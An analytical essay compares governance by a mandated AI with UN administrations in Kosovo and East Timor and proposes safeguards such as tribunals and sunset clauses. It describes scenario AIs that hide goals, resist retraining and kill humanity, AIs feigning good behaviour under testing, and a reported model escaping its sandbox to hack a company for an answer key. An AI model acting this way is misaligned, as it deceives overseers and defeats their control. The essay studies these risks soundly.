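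## What the record suggests about rule by a mandated AI

Nobody has given an AI system authority to govern a territory, so the idea exists only in forecasts and theory. The best-known description is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which the United States and China end an arms race by having their AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between them. The scenario has two endings and is presented as a forecast, not a recommendation.

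In the darker ending, both countries' AIs have goals their makers did not intend. The AIs propose a successor, Consensus-1, whose stated goal is for both nations to flourish, but they build their own goals into it. Public trust grows with each week that passes without trouble, until Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

In the more hopeful ending, the American AI pursues the goals its overseers intend, but the Chinese one does not. The two AIs make a secret deal about the resources of space and draft a public treaty for their governments to sign. Consensus-1 enforces both. Its duty to the treaty takes "precedence over any future orders or retraining attempts", and both countries replace their AI chips with chips that can run only Consensus-1. The American AI tells the White House about the secret terms, while the Chinese AI hides them from Beijing. Countries later join a federal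 world government with "United Nations branding but obvious US control".

Consensus-1 enforces a treaty and does not run schools or courts, so it resembles Bosnia's High Representative more than a UN Special Representative. Its mandate is harder to end than that of either office. UNMIK continues until the Security Council votes to close it, but Consensus-1 would carry on even if both governments agreed to change its orders.

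In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which it describes as a recommendation. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives around 2040. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the earlier scenario, explains the final step in *Introducing Plan A*. Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand them the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still decide everyday policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. In Alexander's account, humans keep control of policy because the aligned AIs let them.

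### Rost's conditions and tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives the most exact definition. He directs an organisation that studies how people might govern advanced AI, and he does not recommend the arrangement he describes. He calls it "bounded superintelligent authority" and sets five conditions:

- an AI far more capable than any person or institution, across many areas of government, has a defined role in a system with several levels of government;
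- a constitution limits its authority to a named field, such as checking that states comply with a treaty;
- national, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else;
- human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role;
- the arrangement ends unless they regularly renew it.

This design is more cautious than the UN's in Kosovo, where UNMIK's authority covered every subject and had no renewal date.

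Rost then applies six tests, each first to an existing institution and then to the AI, which he assumes is at least trying to do its job.

| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people accept the ruler's right to rule, and the reasons it gives? | Software that helped Wisconsin judges assess defendants | Fails; needs new political theory |
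| Accountability | Must the ruler disclose, justify and face consequences? | Central banks | Compromised; better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct the ruler or shut it down? | Roman dictators, with six-month terms | Unsolved; depends on technical research |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what the ruler does? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
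| Subsidiarity | Does the ruler handle only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can the system survive the ruler's failure? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might help |

Rost calls four of these failures structural, because they would persist in any version of the AI that met his definition. Better institutions might repair two of them, for example by having several AIs check each other and independent reviewers enforce the limits of the mandate. The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. It is unclear how anyone could justify a decision to people who could not follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it, or how those people could contest the decision.

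Rost's most useful argument is that a ruler far more capable than its overseers would fail the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination together, because all three depend on overseers who can judge what the ruler has done. In human institutions, one check can make up for another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but it still has to testify to a legislature, and politicians can replace its governor.

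Rost's result depends heavily on his definition of the ruler as incomprehensible. A sceptic might say that judging such a ruler by standards from democratic theory made the result inevitable. Rost replies, fairly, that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. But an AI that had to give reasons people could check would do better on several tests. Rost thinks this requirement would remove the advantage that justified appointing the AI. That seems too strong, because people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves.

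None of Rost's examples is a territorial administration, and no published work appears to compare AI rule directly with the UN's record, so the comparison has to start from the cases themselves. Kosovo adds to Rost's account a case in which the checks on an administration failed together even though its officials were no cleverer than their critics. The Ombudsperson, the Detention Review Commission and the Human Rights Advisory Panel all depended on UNMIK for their rules, and the panel also depended on it for documents. The WHO understood the lead problem well but had no power over UNMIK. Reviewers of an AI steward might lack that power and also be unable to tell when intervention was needed. Better legal design can give them the power, but they would also need technical means of judging the steward's decisions.

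### What greater ability would and would not fix

A capable AI could have prevented many of the failures caused by a lack of knowledge or staff. UNMIK's translations came so late that some judges could not read the law they had to apply. An AI could have issued each regulation in Albanian, Serbian and Romani at the same time, and warned Kouchner that Albanian judges would reject the laws of the 1990s. In East Timor it could have communicated with people in Tetum. The UN's claims office took five years to send the camp families a two-page refusal, whereas an AI could have read the whole file in minutes. Other work needed people to be physically present. An AI at headquarters would not have put enough police on the streets in March 2004 or persuaded a frightened witness to testify.

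Greater ability might also make it harder for the ruler to leave. Joel Beauvais was concerned that Timorese trainees under UNTAET learned little while foreign experts did the work. That concern would apply more strongly to an AI that drafted every budget faster and better than anyone else. Rost describes three ways such a ruler's mandate could grow. Legislatures might give it more subjects because it does well, it might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards, or its work on one subject might easily spread into another because the boundaries between them are unclear. The High Representative's powers in Bosnia grew in a similar way without any superior intelligence. In East Timor, high costs and slow results put pressure on the UN to hand over power. A cheap and competent ruler would face less of that pressure.

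An AI steward would not by itself remove conflicts among the states that grant the mandate, such as the deadlock over Kosovo's status. It might help where the obstacle is distrust. Eastern Slavonia's Serbs depended on Croatian promises that the UN could not enforce after it left. Communities might accept a settlement more readily if both sides trusted a permanent enforcer, but the enforcer would then have to stay, which creates the problem of removing it.

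A capable AI could also carry out a bad agreement efficiently. An obedient AI would have transferred West New Guinea to Indonesia as punctually as UNTEA did, though it might have run better hospitals in the meantime. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* repeats the Papuans' problem on a larger scale, because everyone except two AIs and one government has to live under terms they don't know. Alexander writes that under Plan A, most countries would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in a system run by the United States and China.

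Greater ability would also not fix rules that make the ruler the judge of its own acts. If an AI steward could rewrite the rules of a case against it, as UNMIK did in 2009, its intelligence would not help the complainant. It might even make the problem harder to notice, because a skilled steward would draft the amendment well and give good general reasons for it.

### The lead-contaminated camps with an AI administrator

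To see how much depends on ability and how much on review, suppose a capable AI had governed Kosovo from June 1999 with the Special Representative's powers and UNMIK's budget and human staff, and had tried to carry out its mandate. By the end of 2000, it would have had the study that recommended moving the camp residents.

Without outside review, the AI would probably move the residents, because the harm is severe, only a few hundred people live there, and the AI would not leave the study unread in an office. Critics of AI rule should admit that this would have been far better than what UNMIK did.

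But the families have no protection if the AI decides otherwise. It cannot afford the study's full programme, and if it compared every use of the money, it might calculate that clearing unexploded cluster bomblets would save more children. It might also withhold the health warnings because it predicts that frightened families will return to their ruined neighbourhood and be attacked by their former neighbours. An intelligent AI could make either decision. It could also be mistaken about the cause of the children's symptoms. The authorities were not testing residents regularly, so official records would show little lead poisoning, and an AI that relied on those records might blame poor diet and scrap smelting.

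A mother who complained would get an answer in Romani the same afternoon, much sooner than the UN's answer in 2011, but it would come from the AI administrator she was complaining about. She could not find out whether the AI had weighed her children's interests against those of other children, misread the data or hidden something. If an advisory panel took her side, the AI could reject the panel's advice or change the panel's rules.

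**With binding outside review**, a tribunal exists from the first day. The AI cannot appoint its judges, dismiss them or alter their powers, and the tribunal has money for its own experts. When the mother complains in late 2000, the judges order the AI to hand over the study and publish its health warnings, which costs almost nothing. They also ask the WHO to test the children's blood, so that the evidence does not come only from the AI.

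The AI can still argue that the bomblets are more urgent. The judges might accept this as a reason to delay cleaning the soil, but not as a reason to leave pregnant women in the camps for another winter. They would set a date for moving the families and award compensation from a fund that already holds money. The judges could be wrong, and some other child might die because the AI had to spend money on the camps. But both sides would have argued their case in public, and the tribunal could revise its order when better evidence arrived.

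The example is an easy one for the tribunal in one respect, because any good hospital can measure lead in blood. Other harms appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes how a welfare system might make decisions that people can challenge one by one, yet steadily disadvantage certain groups. To detect such a pattern, a tribunal would need the steward's full records, and perhaps an AI from a different developer to help analyse them.

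### If the results are good

Some would argue that an aligned steward needs no accountability to the people it governs. The Roma families in the camps needed clean land and treatment, and if an AI had provided both in 2000, few would have minded being unable to vote it out. East Timor did well even though its people had almost nowhere to complain. Accountability to the Albanian majority might have done the Roma little good, because Albanians had attacked and destroyed their neighbourhood. A steward that did not need votes could protect an unpopular minority from its neighbours.

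Rost treats the argument from results as the best case for AI government and identifies theories that could support it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have good reason to do. On this view, people need not understand the authority's reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. In another theory, a government is like a trustee. People need not have chosen it, but it must act in their interest and they must be able to revoke its power.

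One reply is that people can be treated well and still lack freedom, because they are subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere. Freedom from such power is called non-domination. In Rost's summary, the political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people lack freedom if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if no one ever does. The families a good administrator moved would still have depended on its goodwill. William Bain's objection to trusteeship is similar, and good results do not answer it either.

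The philosopher David Estlund makes a separate objection. He argues that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to command them, and he calls the mistake of assuming it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may be right about what a patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to force him to eat it. Similarly, even proof that an AI made the best policies would not settle whether it had the right to impose them.

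Chesterman later applied a related idea to AI in *We, the Robots?* (2021), arguing that for some public questions, how an answer is reached and who can be held to account for it may matter more than the answer itself. According to *Regulate against machine*, the Lowy Institute's review of the book, he wants a capable human being to stand behind such decisions. This may seem stricter than his tentative acceptance of benevolent autocracy under the UN, but the autocrat in Dili was an identifiable person whom he expected to leave. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that without reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration, rule by algorithm becomes "governance by no one".

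A defender of the steward can answer that these are luxuries in an emergency. For many people in Kosovo in 1999, the alternative to unchecked UN power was unchecked rule by local armed men, which would have left them no freer and in much more danger. Estlund's point also leaves open what gives anyone else the right to rule when there is no working government. If engineers could prove that a steward was unable to act arbitrarily, it might not dominate anyone, even in Pettit's sense. Rost allows that such strong constraints might one day replace people's ability to contest decisions.

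This counter-reply is persuasive for the first months of an emergency. As a case for lasting rule, it depends on knowing that the steward is aligned and that its results are good. Rost points out that someone must be able to judge the results independently, but a far more capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people care about. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, good results persuade people that Consensus-1 is safe shortly before it kills them. That is fiction, but it shows why a good record cannot prove good intentions when a hostile system would have reason to build the same record. Even with a mathematical proof of alignment, people could disagree about whose values the engineers had built in.

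An aligned steward would presumably win most of its cases, so a tribunal would delay it somewhat and wrongly overturn a few of its good decisions. Without a tribunal, a misaligned or mistaken steward could do unlimited damage. People could die because of the tribunal's wrong rulings, which would become more common as the gap in ability between the steward and the judges grew. That is a reason to limit review, but not to let the steward decide its own cases.

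### How far the precedent reaches

The UN's record is a limited guide because it covers a few small territories, mostly just after wars, with weak institutions and traumatised populations. A stable country that gave an AI one task, such as checking compliance with a treaty, would be in a very different position. An AI that met Rost's five conditions would also have much narrower powers than Kouchner had.

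UN administrators depended on states for troops and money, and on local people for most of their clerks, teachers and judges. The missions were also supposed to be temporary, which caused some of their faults, because an official who expects to leave in eighteen months has little reason to fix a problem that will take five years. An AI with a steady budget and a long mandate might plan better.

The governed might also be better equipped. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo explains that Plan A would spread AI among many companies and countries, with no single global regulator. If the families in Mitrovica had had an AI lawyer as capable as the administrator's, they could have found the study, drafted their complaint and spotted the trap in the 2009 rules. That would reduce Rost's problem of overseers who cannot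 judge the ruler, provided their AI did not share the ruler's faults or loyalties.

In other ways, an AI steward would be harder to hold to account than UNMIK was. Kosovo was one small territory, and its people could get help from foreign newspapers, human rights groups, the WHO and the Council of Europe. Some could also move abroad. The outside groups could not compel UNMIK to act, but without them there would be little public record of what happened in the camps. A steward with worldwide authority might have no court, press or country outside its reach.

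People governed by a mandated AI might also lose the leverage that worked best in Kosovo and East Timor. Albanian judges got their way in 1999 because UNMIK needed their labour, and Timorese ministers could threaten to resign. A steward with AI officials and robot police would not need local judges or ministers. Kokotajlo similarly warns that governments have less incentive to care about unemployed citizens who are "just mouths to feed". In the *AI 2040* scenario, which he considers a good outcome, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37.

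Revoking an AI's mandate would also be harder. People in Kosovo, with help from powerful states, ended UNMIK's rule by ignoring it. Nobody could end Consensus-1's rule that way in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, because it runs on most of both countries' chips. A country that wanted to break the treaty by attacking the other would first have to win a civil war.

### Five conditions for a mandate

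The cases suggest five conditions that states should meet before they give an AI authority to govern. Some of these conditions depend on corrigibility, which means that the AI accepts correction, restriction or shutdown by those entitled to order it.

| Condition | The case behind it | What it would require | Does it depend on corrigibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sunset clause | UNMIK, which no one has been able to close, against UNTAET's fixed dates | Authority ends on a set date unless human institutions renew it | Yes, unless people can physically cut the AI off |
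| A binding tribunal, in place first | Kosovo's detentions and camps, both of which began before any panel existed | Judges whom the AI cannot choose, remove or restrict | Partly; it can bind human officials, but the AI must also obey |
| Disclosure duties | The unpublished lead study of 2000 | Automatic publication of risks to health, spending and reasons for decisions | Partly; outsiders can keep the records, but explanations must be honest |
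| A compensation fund | The trust fund for the Mitrovica families, which received 10,000 dollars | Compulsory contributions, paid in advance and held by someone else | No |
| An override held by the governed | West New Guinea, where two states decided and the Papuans could not | A vote or elected body that can suspend the AI's authority | Yes |

A sunset clause creates its own risk, because a single state could veto the renewal of an AI that was keeping the peace, as China did with the UN force in Macedonia. States could reduce this risk by letting a large majority renew the mandate, with no vetoes. They would also need people who could take over when the mandate ended, because if an AI had run the tax office for twenty years, nobody else would know how to collect taxes.

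The clause also needs a fixed end date. A mandate that ended only when the steward or its sponsors judged that people were ready could drag on, as the High Representative's has in Bosnia.

Plan A contains a physical kind of sunset clause. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports the view that treaties do not last forever, so any computing power built after the deal should be easy to destroy if the deal collapses. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. This reduces the need to trust an AI to switch itself off, but it gives control to two governments, not to the people they govern. It is also designed for the years before the AIs take over the sovereignty layer.

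When the tribunal is set up matters as much as what powers it has. Promising to add judges once the emergency has passed would repeat UNMIK's mistake. The steward should also not be able to amend the tribunal's founding text.

Disclosure would have been the easiest way to protect the camp families. The steward should have to publish certain kinds of information, such as evidence of a danger to health, without first deciding whether publication is wise. The few facts that need to stay secret, such as an informant's name, could go only to the judges. Regular reports are not enough, as the gaps in the Board of Peace's public accounts show.

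The fund is the easiest condition to meet because it needs only money and someone independent to hold it. It is also the weakest protection, since no payment can undo lead poisoning. But if the steward or its sponsors had to refill the fund after each award, ignoring a known danger would at least cost them money.

The override is the hardest to design. Serbs and Roma in Kosovo would have had good reason to fear one that let a simple majority remove every restraint on the majority's leaders. One answer is to let voters or an elected assembly suspend the steward and restore human government, but not abolish the tribunal or minorities' rights. If the steward had worldwide authority, it is unclear who "the governed" would be. One vote per state would give a tiny country as much say as India, while one vote per person could leave small peoples as unprotected as the Papuans were.

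### How well people can correct AI now

The two conditions that would let people end a steward's rule, the sunset clause and the override, are also the ones that depend most on corrigibility. Rost considers how a very capable AI might come to accept correction. It might be aligned enough to want to, but then people must already have solved alignment. Engineers might make resistance impossible, but no one has shown how to do this at that level of ability. If the AI lacks the ability to resist, it is not the superior ruler that the proposal assumes. He leaves open that an AI might conclude it should accept correction, because keeping people's trust helps it govern.

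Current tools for overseeing AI are only partly effective. Rost reports that methods for examining a model's internals can identify individual features but do not explain its decisions, and that weaker systems can only partly supervise stronger ones. He adds that the field is moving quickly, so some of these problems may prove easier than they look.

A recent incident gives more direct evidence. The 2026 interview with Kokotajlo describes how an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of an isolated test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. The model got past a technical barrier to do better on a test, though nobody had told it to seek power. A steward with a target to meet, such as a lower crime rate, might have a similar reason to get around a court order. One incident does not show how often such things happen, and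 developers can learn from it.

In Kokotajlo's opinion, which reflects his long-held view that the risks are severe, nobody can really control AIs now. He points out that a capable AI with the wrong goals could recognise that it was being tested and behave well until it no longer needed to, a problem that more testing may not solve. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments followed Plan A.

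Others in the project think more safe use is possible before that point. *Introducing Plan A* argues that guarded data centres, AIs that monitor each other and constant attempts to break the defences could contain systems as able as the best humans. Alexander does not expect those methods to contain a superintelligence, and the plan delays any transfer of sovereign power until people are very certain that the AI is aligned. In the discussion under the *AI 2040* announcement, a reply on behalf of the project accepted that it may be very difficult to make AIs philosophically competent enough to trust with the largest questions.

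States that appointed an AI steward today could therefore pay into a fund, set up a tribunal and keep the records outside the steward's control. They could also write an end date into its mandate, but they could not yet be confident that a highly capable steward would stop governing on that date.
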